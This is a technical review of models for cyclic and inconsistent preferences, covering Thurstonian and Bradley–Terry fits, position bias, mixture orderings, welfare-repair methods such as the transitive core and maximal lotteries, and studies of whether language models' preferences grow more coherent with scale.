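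Rankings that last for a while are easier to detect. If the student asked about all three pairs on one day, the professor would never give cyclic answers, whereas the person with the fixed cycle would do so a third of the time. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) criticises the assumption that people draw a new ranking for every choice. His alternative, in *A Comparison of Two Stochastic Mixture Models of Choice*, is to assume that preferences stay fixed within a block of trials while answers are subject to independent errors, and to analyse which answers occur together. Repeating a question within a block then gives an estimate of the error rate, because if the answer changes, one of the answers must be a mistake.

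In simulations in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, the triangle inequalities could not reliably distinguish transitive from intransitive preferences, but Birnbaum's method could. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, object that Birnbaum's tests of whether repeated answers are independent have unknown false-positive rates. That objection concerns the evidence that people's answers depend on one another, and even if it is correct, choice shares still leave out the same information.

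### Options whose value varies

A near-even choice can also come from one noisy option. A Thurstonian model can represent this by giving each option its own variance, as Mazeika and colleagues do. If option i has mean utility m(i) and standard deviation d(i), the equal-variance formula becomes

P(i over j) = Φ((m(i) − m(j)) / √(d(i)² + d(j)²)).

Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1:

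- A beats B with probability Φ(1/√101), or 54%.
- B beats C with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76%.
- A beats C with probability Φ(2/√101), or 58%.

A has the highest mean, but its utility varies so much that choices between A and the other options look almost random. The model satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, because the option with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time. It violates strong stochastic transitivity, which would require A to be chosen over C at least 76% of the time. Bradley–Terry and equal-variance Thurstonian models always satisfy the strong condition.

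A single pair can't show whether a preference is slight or an option is noisy. The 54% for A over B would also result from two options with standard deviations of 1 and means only 0.14 apart. Comparisons with more options help, because a noisy option stays close to even odds against rivals with quite different means, while a slight difference in means brings only that pair close to even. Three options still aren't enough, because after the zero point and scale are fixed, the model has four free parameters and only three choice probabilities to estimate them from. With five options, it has eight free parameters and ten probabilities.

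Separate variances also change what the fit does to the invented agent, but they still limit which patterns of choice the model can produce. If A leads B by x standard deviations of the difference between their draws, and B leads C by y, then the gap between the means of A and C is at least x × d(A) + y × d(C), where d is the standard deviation of an option's draws. This sum is at least √(d(A)² + d(C)²) times the smaller of x and y. A must therefore beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is less frequent.

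The agent chose B over C in 16 of 20 trials but A over C in only nine, so the fit has to compromise. The best compromise gives both choices a probability of (16 + 9)/40 = 62.5% and leaves A over B at 90%. The fit approaches this by making C's utility vary far more than A's or B's. The equal-variance fit gave 65% for A over B, 55% for B over C and 69% for A over C, so separate variances preserve the strong preference for A over B and weaken the one for B over C less. They still reverse the agent's slight preference for C over A. The gap between the mean utilities of A and B is tiny compared with the spread of C's utility, even though the agent reliably prefers A to B. The fit attributes the cycle to noise in C, but a threshold rule could produce the same counts with no noise in C.

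### Always picking the first option

Language models sometimes choose an option because of where it appears in the question. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ask about each pair of outcomes in both orders, usually ten times per order, and average the results. If a model always picks the option labelled A, each outcome wins half the time, so the utility fit treats the model as indifferent between them.

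The researchers argue that a model is indifferent when it picks the same letter in both orders. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chose option A in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. The model seems to have a preference when the options differ enough and to fall back on a default letter when they don't. On a sample of close pairs, GPT-4o tended to default to A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to B. Averaging the two orders also improved predictions of choices left out of the fit, across a wide range of models.

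That improvement is weaker evidence for indifference than it looks, because averaging should improve the predictions whether the model making the choices is indifferent or biased by position. The utility model has no term for position, so any effect of position acts as noise, and averaging removes most of it.

Suppose a model slightly prefers the car to the money, with log-odds of 0.5, and that being listed first adds 3 to an option's log-odds. It chooses the car 97% of the time when the car comes first and 8% of the time when it comes second. The average is 52%, which is close to indifference, but without the bias the model would choose the car 62% of the time. In about a third of experiments with ten trials in each order, this model would pick the first option all 20 times. If the amount of money were low enough to raise the log-odds for the car to 6 before the order effect, the model would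 choose the car at least 95% of the time in either order. The same bias can therefore produce GPT-4o's whole pattern even if the model is never indifferent.

Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities would recover the preference in this example, since (3.5 − 2.5)/2 = 0.5. This fails when a model gives the same answer every time, because the log-odds are then infinite. Experimenters could also offer a third answer, "no preference", as Regenwetter and colleagues recommend for people. Testing more sums between $1,000 and $10,000 would help, because a model that values money should be exactly indifferent between the car and only one sum. If it chose option A at both $3,000 and $4,000, indifference alone couldn't explain both choices.

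### Mixed orderings in language models

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that language models' cycles come from several consistent orderings, as the professor's do. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should kill, which US city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair in both orders, with four wordings of the instructions and random letters labelling the two options.

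The researchers first tested for a single ordering. For each set of three items, taken in Borda order, they measured how far the choice probabilities fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They then fitted a curve that, like Yamasaki's, never falls and converts the gap between two items' Borda scores into a choice probability. They simulated 1,000 datasets from this curve to estimate how large a shortfall sampling noise would create. The actual shortfalls were significantly larger, even within a single wording and order. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 9 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

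Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices if noise is independent and identically distributed across items. Thurstonian models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity only if the noise has the same distribution for every item, although Chawla and colleagues describe all of them as satisfying it. A model with means of 6, 0.6 and 0 and standard deviations of 10, 0.5 and 0.5 gives 71% for A over B, 80% for B over C and 73% for A over C. With enough trials, this model would fail their test even though its mean utilities form a single ordering. The test therefore doesn't rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

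A significant majority cycle would be stronger evidence, because separate variances can't produce one. Chawla and colleagues report a possible example from GPT-OSS 20B. It would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But their reported tests don't establish how many such cycles exceed chance.

Their second step was to fit a mixture. At each trial the fitted model picks one of up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores. Within the chosen set k, it tosses a fair coin with probability α(k) and otherwise follows the scores, so

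P(i over j) = α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × 1/(1 + e^(s(j) − s(i))).

The coin toss represents refusals to take a side. To count orderings, the researchers use a measure that takes their weights into account. Two equally common orderings count as 2, and the count falls towards 1 as one of them comes to dominate. Human answers to the car dilemmas split into orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives a count of about 2.6. The most common one protects children and pregnant women, and the second protects doctors and executives. The counts for the language models were:

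| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

\* The fitting procedure did not converge well.

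Some of these orderings probably come from confusion and have little to do with values. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's most common ordering puts it 41st, and two others, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third.

Mixed orderings don't explain every case in the table. Eight of the 28 counts are 1.0, yet the models failed the test for a single ordering in those cases too. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives has one of the largest excesses, nearly 8 percentage points, but the mixture fit finds only one ordering. A single set of Bradley–Terry scores obeys strong stochastic transitivity, with or without coin tosses, so something else must be causing the inconsistency there, possibly separate variances or a threshold rule. The highest counts also need caution, because the limit was five orderings and the method recovered simulated mixtures of five less accurately than smaller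 ones.

Predictions on new pairs offer some support for mixtures. Chawla and colleagues left out all the choices on a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and repeated this for each fifth. The mixture matched or beat the single-ordering models in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and car dilemmas. It gained little on jokes and populations, which they attribute to the fitted mixtures having nearly one ordering, but the ordering counts for those tasks reach 3.5 and 4.9.

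Better predictions show that one ordering leaves out something systematic, but not that the model actually switches between orderings. The fit uses only the number of wins in each pair, so, like the triangle inequalities, it can't always distinguish mixed orderings from indifference. If every pair among A, B and C splits evenly, the agent might have no preferences, or it might rank them A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could also look like several orderings, and that they have no independent check on the orderings they found. One such check would be to ask a model about several pairs in the same conversation. If it adopts one ordering per conversation, answers that fit the same ordering should occur together more often than the separate choice shares predict.

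### Close options and hidden differences

A choice can also be nearly even because the chooser fails to notice an important difference. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". Two answers from an AI system might be almost equally good, or one might contain a subtle but serious error that a hurried reader would miss. Either case can produce a 55% preference, which a Bradley–Terry fit represents as a small difference in utility.

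Xing's model describes the log-odds of a choice as

log-odds = default + attention × difference in value.

The default covers influences such as position, format and habit. Attention measures how strongly the real difference affects the choice, and it can vary from pair to pair. The idea comes from economic models in which people gather information before choosing. The harder this is, the less attention they give to the difference.

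The consistent version of the invented agent chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 80% and A over C 55%. If the defaults are zero, the values must follow the order A, B, C. The gap between A and C is then the sum of the other two gaps, so the agent's weakest preference is between the two options furthest apart in value. With values of 2, 1 and 0, for example, attention is 2.20 for A and B, 1.39 for B and C, and only 0.10 for A and C. Attention alone can't explain the original agent's choices, because choosing C over A 55% of the time also requires a default in favour of C.

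Allowing defaults makes the values impossible to identify. Pick any values for the options and any amount of attention for each pair. Setting

default = observed log-odds − attention × difference in value

then reproduces the choice probabilities exactly. One could even claim that C is the agent's favourite and A its least favourite, and the data would fit just as well. Xing proves that this holds for any set of choice probabilities, so more trials of the same kind can't settle the question. Without defaults, the data constrain the order of the options but still say nothing about how far apart they are, since attention can make up for any change in the gaps.

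Assumptions about defaults or attention can narrow the possibilities. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the Bradley–Terry scores are the true values on a different scale. Even then, the number of trials needed to find out which of two options is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about 100 times as many trials. Recording more than the choice can also help. Xing uses data from a perceptual task to show that response times and eye movements carry information that the choices don't contain.

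## Can inconsistent choices be repaired without forcing one complete ordering?

Inconsistent choices can be repaired without forcing one complete ordering in at least three ways. An economist can keep only the comparisons that the choices clearly support and leave the rest open. A statistician can add a cyclic component to the scores so the model reproduces the cycle. Or the agent can choose by lottery when no option beats all the others. None of these methods has to reverse the invented agent's weak preference for C over A. But the first can discard strong preferences along with the weak one, and the lottery is most likely to pick C, which the Kemeny and Bradley–Terry orders both rank last.

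### Unambiguous choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose judging welfare from choices alone. An agent unambiguously chooses x over y if it never chooses y when x is available. This must hold for menus of every size and in every circumstance that the economist counts as relevant, such as the order of the options on a list. If the agent sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, neither is ranked above the other.

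Their first example has the same cycle as the invented agent's, but with one firm choice from each menu. The agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and it chooses A when all three are on offer. It never chooses B when A is available, or C when B is available, so A ranks above B and B above C. A and C are left unranked because the agent chooses C when only those two are on offer but A when B is also available.

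The choice from the full menu, not the strength of the preferences, determines which comparison stays open. If the agent had chosen B from all three options, the comparison of A with B would be open and C would rank above A.

If the agent is only ever offered pairs, the relation reproduces the cycle. It cannot do so if the agent also chooses from the full menu of A, B and C. If A ranked above B, B above C and C above A, the agent would never choose an option when the one ranked above it was available, so it could choose nothing from the three.

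The word "never" makes the rule strict. The invented agent chose B over A twice and C over B four times, so all three of its comparisons stay open. Bernheim and Rangel consider a looser rule based on what the agent ordinarily chooses, which disregards rare exceptions. If "ordinarily" meant at least 75% of the time, this rule would rank A over B and B over C but leave A and C open. They object that the frequencies depend on which variations of a question the experimenter includes, and that the rare circumstance may be the one in which the agent understands its options best.

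Bernheim and Rangel's "Beyond Revealed Preference" proposes excluding choices when there is evidence that the agent misperceived the options, as when American visitors to Britain look only to the left before stepping into the road. Using the remaining choices, it ranks one option above another only if the second is never chosen when both are available. This can leave some pairs unranked, but Bernheim and Rangel prove that, given the same choices, no other relation can rank those pairs without overruling a choice.

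### The transitive core

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, assumes that the agent has a consistent preference ordering but sometimes makes mistakes. His method starts from choices between pairs and keeps "x is at least as good as y" only if both of these hold for every option z:

- If z is at least as good as x, then z is at least as good as y.
- If y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

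Nishimura proves that this is the only rule that satisfies six axioms. One axiom forbids inferring a preference that the choices do not show. Another requires the rule to keep every preference that lies outside all cycles, however weak.

The transitive core keeps none of the preferences in a three-option cycle. It drops A over B because C beats A but loses to B, and it drops the other two for the same kind of reason. It therefore discards the invented agent's 90% and 80% preferences along with its 55% one. It can also discard many preferences when the list is longer. Suppose an agent ranks ten options consistently, except that it prefers the worst to the best. Reversing that one preference would remove every cycle, but the transitive core keeps only the 28 preferences among the middle eight options and leaves open all 17 that involve the best or the worst.

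The result also depends on how the economist treats mixed answers. Nishimura counts them as indifference, which would make the invented agent indifferent between all three options. If we count only the 55% preference as indifference, the transitive core ranks A above C, because B loses to A and beats C. It drops the strong preference for A over B, because C ties with A but loses to B, and it drops the strong preference for B over C for a similar reason. The only ranking left goes against the agent's slight preference for C over A.

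The method does much better when inconsistency comes from differences too small to notice. Suppose a person cannot detect a difference in utility of 1 or less. Options worth 5.0 and 5.4 seem equally good to her, but an option worth 6.2 seems better than the 5.0 option and only as good as the 5.4 option. This is evidence that the 5.4 option is better than the 5.0 option. Nishimura proves that if the options vary continuously and their utilities span more than twice the threshold, the transitive core recovers the whole utility ordering, including preferences too weak to appear in any direct choice.

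Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, keep two relations instead of replacing one with the other. The first contains the rankings that the agent finds obvious and may be incomplete, while the second contains its actual choices and may have cycles. If the agent obviously ranks A above B and chooses B over C, it must not choose C over A. No preference in a three-option cycle can therefore count as obvious, even if the agent makes that choice with 90% probability.

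### Keeping the cycle in the model

A statistician can predict the agent's choices without removing the cycle. Okahara and colleagues model the log-odds of a choice as the sum of the difference between two scores, a cyclic term and, where data are available, the effects of known attributes of the pair.

For the invented agent, the Hodge decomposition gives both the scores and the cyclic part. Adding the cyclic part back to the scores restores the observed log-odds of every pair, so the model preserves the direction and strength of all three preferences.

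A cyclic part does not always produce a preference cycle. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov show that three options with equally spaced scores form a cycle only if the cyclic part is more than twice the gap between neighbouring scores, because it has to outweigh the gap between the top and bottom options. A smaller cyclic part changes the strength of the preferences but not their direction.

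The exact fit is not very impressive, because the model has as many free parameters as there are pairs of options. With n options, it has n − 1 free scores and (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 free cyclic terms. For the 500 outcomes in the study by Mazeika and colleagues, that means 499 scores and 124,251 cyclic terms. Without further assumptions, such a model can reproduce any set of choice probabilities but cannot predict the choice within an untested pair.

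Okahara and colleagues add a prior that pulls small cyclic effects towards zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged. Singh and Davidov look for the smallest set of three-option cycles that explains the data, but they show that two different sets can be equally small.

If the invented agent's scores stayed fixed, removing more than about 16% of the cyclic part would reverse the agent's weak preference for C over A. Removing the whole cyclic part would still leave A ahead of B and B ahead of C.

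For users who need to make decisions, Okahara and colleagues also offer a graph that shows only the preferences whose direction is credible. The user sets a limit on the expected share of wrong arrows. In a simplified version where every choice probability is equally likely beforehand, the chance that the agent prefers C to A is 67% after 20 trials per pair, while the other two directions are more than 99% certain. With a limit of 5%, the graph includes A over B and B over C but omits C over A, because including it would raise the expected share of wrong arrows to 11%. If the agent had chosen C in 1,100 of 2,000 trials, the graph would include all three arrows and show the cycle.

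### Choosing by lottery

The third approach determines what the agent should pick from the full menu when every option loses to another. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) models this choice as a two-player game. Each player chooses a lottery over the options, and a player's payoff is the probability that the agent prefers the option drawn from that player's lottery to the one drawn from the other's. The solution is a lottery that no other lottery beats more than half the time. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery when the payoffs come from majority margins, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also uses the name "von Neumann winner".

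Take the invented agent's choice probabilities as the payoffs, and let a, b and c be the chances of drawing A, B and C. The lottery must break even against an opponent who always plays the same option. Subtracting one half from every payoff gives three conditions:

- Against A: 0.05c − 0.40b = 0.
- Against B: 0.40a − 0.30c = 0.
- Against C: 0.30b − 0.05a = 0.

So a is six times b, and c is eight times b. The lottery gives A a 40% chance, B about 7% and C about 53%.

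In a three-option cycle, each option's chance is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. C has the highest chance because the preference for A over B is the strongest, and B has the lowest because the preference for C over A is the weakest. With log-odds as payoffs, the chances are 37% for A, 5% for B and 58% for C. If the payoffs record only which option wins the majority, each option has a chance of one third.

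On a menu of two, the same rule always picks the majority's choice, so it turns the agent's 55% preference for C over A into choosing C every time.

Adding copies of C to the lottery also leaves the chances of A and B unchanged, since the copies share C's 53%. The same copies can reverse the preference for A over B in a Bradley–Terry fit or a Kemeny ranking.

Munos and colleagues argue that lotteries are less sensitive to small changes in the data than a reward model, which scores each answer separately. They imagine three groups of people whose combined preferences over three answers form a cycle. If the first group makes up 31% of the population and the others 34.5% each, the lottery picks two of the answers with probability 34.5% each and the third with probability 31%. A system that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward always gives the same answer, but switches to another if the first group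 becomes slightly larger than the others.

That comparison holds while the preferences remain cyclic, but the lottery can change abruptly when a cycle breaks. If the invented agent had chosen C over A in nine trials instead of 11, A would beat both other options and its chance in the lottery would rise from 40% to 100%. C's would fall from 53% to zero. The Bradley–Terry and Kemeny orders would both stay A, B, C. A small sample is most likely to get the direction of a preference wrong when the preference is close to one half, and here that direction largely determines the lottery's probabilities.

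Munos and colleagues used this approach to train language models to summarise text. They trained a preference model to compare two summaries directly, then trained the summarising model to win these comparisons against another model. In one variant, the other model was a blend of the summarising model's current and original versions. The result is a policy for choosing, not a utility function. An agent that maximised expected utility would mix A, B and C only if it valued them equally, and the invented agent's choices between pairs show that it does not value them equally.

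### The case for a single ordering

A relation that leaves A and C unranked doesn't help a government that must give someone one of them. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, therefore accept that a guide to welfare will go against some choices. For each choice, they count the options on the menu that a proposed ordering ranks above the chosen one. The chosen option would have to swap places with each of these for the ordering to explain the choice. The best ordering has the lowest average count, and that average is the swaps index.

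When every menu is a pair, this ordering is the Kemeny ranking. For the invented agent, the ordering is A, B, C, which reverses the agent's preference for C over A, and the index is 17/60, or 0.28. A consistent agent scores 0, and one that chooses by coin toss approaches 0.5 as trials accumulate. Larger menus add information about how bad a mistake was. Under the order A, B, C, choosing B from all three options counts as one swap and choosing C counts as two.

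The swaps index accounts for how often each choice occurs, which the first two methods ignore. Apesteguia and Ballester give an example with plenty of evidence for x over y and y over z, and a little evidence against that order. Suppose 45% of the observations are choices of x over y, 45% are y over z, 5% are z over x, and 5% are choices of y from all three. The swaps ordering is x, y, z. The unambiguous choice relation ranks z above x, because the agent never chose x when z was available. The transitive core ranks y above x. In this example, the methods that leave some comparisons open let rare observations settle the rest.

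Apesteguia and Ballester also prove that their method finds the agent's true ordering if, for any two options, the agent chooses the better one more often across the menus that contain both. Several standard models of error meet this condition, including random utility with identically distributed noise and occasional accidental choices. The condition can fail when the agent overlooks some options, because it may then rarely choose a good one. Lu (2023) extends the result to consumer choices with infinitely many options and finds that some models meet the required condition and others violate it.

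For choices between pairs, this theorem covers only agents whose majority cycles would disappear with enough trials. If the invented agent really chooses C over A 55% of the time, no ordering meets the condition, and the theorem doesn't justify calling those choices mistakes. Apesteguia and Ballester advise more caution when the index is high, and suggest looking at smaller sets of options or adopting a specific model of the agent's errors.

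### Is there a true ordering to recover?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject the idea that inconsistent choices are distorted expressions of consistent preferences. "Preference purification", the philosopher Daniel Hausman's term, means treating the inconsistencies as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have preferred without them. They argue that this approach assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that economists use psychology to explain the shell's errors but take the inner agent's rationality for granted.

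In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while others who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told that the mug is already yours seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one, such as a Mars bar rather than an apple, if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. These choices also conflict, and no standard of consistency can determine whether the apple or the Mars bar was the mistake.

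Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plain mistakes. A household that pays more than it needs to for identical electricity has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price without relying on anyone's judgment. The invented agent's options have no such external ranking. Reversing the agent's preference for C over A changes the fewest choices, but that does not make the preference a mistake.

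The objection applies directly to the transitive core and to the recovery theorem for the swaps index, since both assume a true ordering behind the choices. It has less force against the unambiguous choice relation, because Bernheim and Rangel define welfare in terms of choice and make no claim about underlying objectives. They exclude choices as mistakes only when the agent misunderstood which options it had. Intransitive models and lotteries do not need a hidden ordering.

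In reply, Hausman questioned the claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence about them. He also distinguished his position from the behavioural economists'. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they had criticised.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Purified preferences can then be defined as those a person would have if their attitudes were coherent, without assuming an inner reasoner. This answers the psychological objection, but coherence alone does not determine which ordering to assign to the invented agent, because all six orderings of A, B and C are coherent.

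*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to a choice between two axioms. The first is that what is good for a person does not depend on the context of the choice. The second, consumer sovereignty, gives authority to the person's own choices. A single ordering satisfies the first axiom by overruling some of the agent's choices. For the invented agent, these include 11 choices of C over A. The unambiguous choice relation overrules none of the agent's choices, but it does not rank any of the options in these data.

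## Do language models' preferences become more coherent with scale?

More capable language models have fewer cycles in their preferences, and a utility function predicts their answers more accurately. One large study found both results with hypothetical outcomes, and another found fewer cycles among tasks that the models then had to carry out. Cycle counts and prediction accuracy also improve when a model's preferences merely become stronger, so neither shows how much of the improvement comes from greater consistency. A third study improved an option step by step and checked whether models chose it more often. Even capable models were often inconsistent, and consistency did not improve steadily with size.

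### Five hundred outcomes and 23 models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-weight and five proprietary chat models, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B (half a billion parameters) to Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models made most of their forced choices between outcomes at a temperature of 1, which means they drew each answer at random according to the probabilities they had computed. At a temperature of 0, a model always gives its most probable answer.

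Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly, so the researchers chose pairs adaptively:

- They began with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers.
- They then looked for untested pairs whose fitted utilities were close and whose outcomes had been in few comparisons so far.
- They asked about a random batch of those pairs, refitted the model and repeated the process.

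For the same number of questions, this predicted choices better than picking pairs at random.

The researchers compared the models' coherence with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Higher-scoring models chose more decisively and produced fewer cycles in randomly sampled sets of three outcomes, with a cycle rate below 1% in the largest models. The researchers also used the fitted utilities to predict choices on pairs left out of the fit. They rounded the choice probabilities to a preference for one option and counted how often prediction and choice agreed. This accuracy rose steadily with scale.

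Other results also suggested that preferences become more coherent with scale. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The largest models gave their highest-utility answer to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. Pairs of more capable models tended to have more similar utilities.

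Because of rounding, a fit can score high accuracy even when it changes the strength of preferences. A Bradley–Terry fit to the consistent version of the invented agent cuts its 90% preference to 69% and raises its 55% preference to 76%, but it would score 100% because it gets all three directions right. High accuracy therefore shows only that a fit reverses few preferences.

### Weak preferences can look inconsistent

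Suppose an agent's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, with A's score 0.2 above B's and B's 0.2 above C's. The agent chooses A over B 55% of the time, B over C 55% and A over C 60%. Its majority preferences contain no cycle. If we ask about each pair once, though, its answers can form a cycle in two ways:

- A over B, B over C and C over A, with probability 0.550 × 0.550 × 0.401 = 0.121.
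- B over A, C over B and A over C, with probability 0.450 × 0.450 × 0.599 = 0.121.

The cycle rate is about 24%, almost the same as the 25% that coin tosses would give. Multiplying the score gaps by ten makes them 2, 2 and 4. The agent then chooses A over B and B over C 88% of the time each, and A over C 98% of the time. Its cycle rate falls to 2 × 0.881 × 0.881 × 0.018, or about 3%, even though it still ranks the options in the same order.

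The two kinds of cycle are equally likely because a Bradley–Terry agent's log-odds sum to zero around the loop. If p, q and r are its three choice probabilities, its cycle rate is therefore

2 × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) × r(1 − r)).

For a perfectly consistent agent, the cycle rate depends only on how far each choice probability is from one half, so it measures only the strength of the agent's preferences.

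| Gap between neighbours | A over B | A over C | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 60% | 24% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 13% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 3% |
| 2.6 | 93% | 99% | just under 1% |

A very low cycle rate is still evidence that majority cycles are rare. If an agent's majority choices among three options form a cycle, then asking it once about each pair will produce a cycle at least 25% of the time. A model with an average cycle rate of 1% can therefore have majority cycles in at most 4% of its sets of three. So the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested have few majority cycles. It is harder to tell what changed between the small models and the large ones, because a small model with a cycle rate of 20% might have many majority cycles, or it might have a consistent order and weak preferences.

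Counting cycles in majority choices reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With 20 trials per pair, the agent with gaps of 0.2 still has a cycle in its majority choices about 9% of the time, while the agent with gaps of 2 almost never does.

Accuracy on left-out pairs has the same weakness. Suppose an agent prefers A to B but chooses A only 55% of the time. In 20 trials, A wins a majority about 59% of the time and ties about 16% of the time. Even if we knew the agent's preference for certain and predicted A, we would be right only about 67% of the time, counting a tie as half. If the agent chose A 88% of the time, the same prediction would almost never fail.

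Some later work defines coherence partly by how strong a model's preferences are. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a similar method, with 12,500 comparisons among 500 concepts and an equal-variance Thurstonian fit. One of its statistics is 0 for a completely ambivalent model and 1 for a model that always picks the higher-ranked item. An agent with a perfectly stable ranking would score close to 0 if it picked the higher-ranked item only 55% of the time.

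One way to separate strength from consistency is to compare the observed cycle rate with the rate that a fitted model predicts. The invented agent's single answers form a cycle 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.45 = 41% of the time, but its Bradley–Terry fit predicts only 22%. For the agent with gaps of 0.2, both rates are 24%. If the excess over the prediction shrank as language models became more capable, that would be evidence of growing consistency. Chawla and colleagues made a similar comparison between language models and a simulated single ordering, but they tested only seven models and were not looking for an effect of scale.

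### Choosing tasks and then doing them

A model might answer differently if its choice had consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models choices between tasks and had them do the tasks they chose. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer and then answered it. Most of the questions came from Quora and fell into nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. A tenth category contained questions written to elicit what models produce when they can write about anything. Nearly every model preferred this category to the others. In another experiment, each model chose between two professional assignments from GDPval, a set of realistic work tasks, and began the one it chose. The researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens, or word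 fragments, to save money, without warning the models.

Each model saw 900 pairs of questions and 720 pairs of assignments, with the options in random order. Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the observed choices and compared them with an index of general capability. On the questions, the logarithm of the cycle rate fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. The models' preferences also grew stronger, with correlations of 0.51 on questions and 0.55 on assignments. Cycles would have become rarer as preferences strengthened even if the models' consistency had stayed the same, so these correlations don't measure how much consistency improved.

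The choice of questions also matters, because every set of three took its questions from three different categories. The typical gap between a model's favourite and least favourite category corresponds to choosing the favourite about 97% of the time. A firm ranking of categories would therefore prevent many cycles, even if a model had no stable ranking of the questions within a category.

Position bias also complicates the result, because the cycle count did not correct for it. If a model always picks the first option and the order is random, its choices are effectively random too, so about 25% of its sets of three will form cycles. Some biases were very large. On the assignments, listing an option first made the odds that Llama 3.3 70B would choose it 257 times as high. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose bias would make them choose one position at least 76%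 of the time between equally good options.

| Tasks | Models | Correlation with capability | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, all models | 20 | −0.67 (p < 0.01) | −0.65 (p < 0.01) |
| Questions, without strongly biased models | 14 | −0.60 (p = 0.02) | −0.43 (p = 0.13) |
| Assignments, without strongly biased models | 13 | −0.25 (p = 0.42) | −0.22 (p = 0.48) |

Before the biased models were removed, the correlation for the assignments ranged from −0.41 to −0.63 across six other measures of capability, two of which covered only 15 or 16 of the 20 models. Removing the biased models therefore seems to have weakened the trend considerably. The trend may still exist, because with only 13 models, an observed correlation of −0.25 is compatible with true values from about −0.7 to +0.35.

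Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures, because a model whose choices form cycles is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for someone who has to rely on the model's choices. The cause matters more for preference repair, because averaging over the two orders can remove much of the position bias without deciding which of the model's preferences to reverse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) suggests measuring the bias directly by offering the same option under both labels. The model should then give each label a probability of one half, and any difference must come from the labels or their positions.

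Reasoning may also explain part of the trend. The six least capable models in the study answered without reasoning, while the six most capable could all reason before answering. Models that reasoned had less position bias on average, and all six models that the filter removed from the question data answered without reasoning. The study therefore can't fully separate the effect of capability from the effect of reasoning.

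### Consistent direction, different strength

Wasson and colleagues tested consistency and strength separately. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation, including breaches of loyalty, sanctity and fairness. Each model judged 12 sets, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. The researchers took the choice probabilities from the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer, which avoids the sampling noise of repeated trials.

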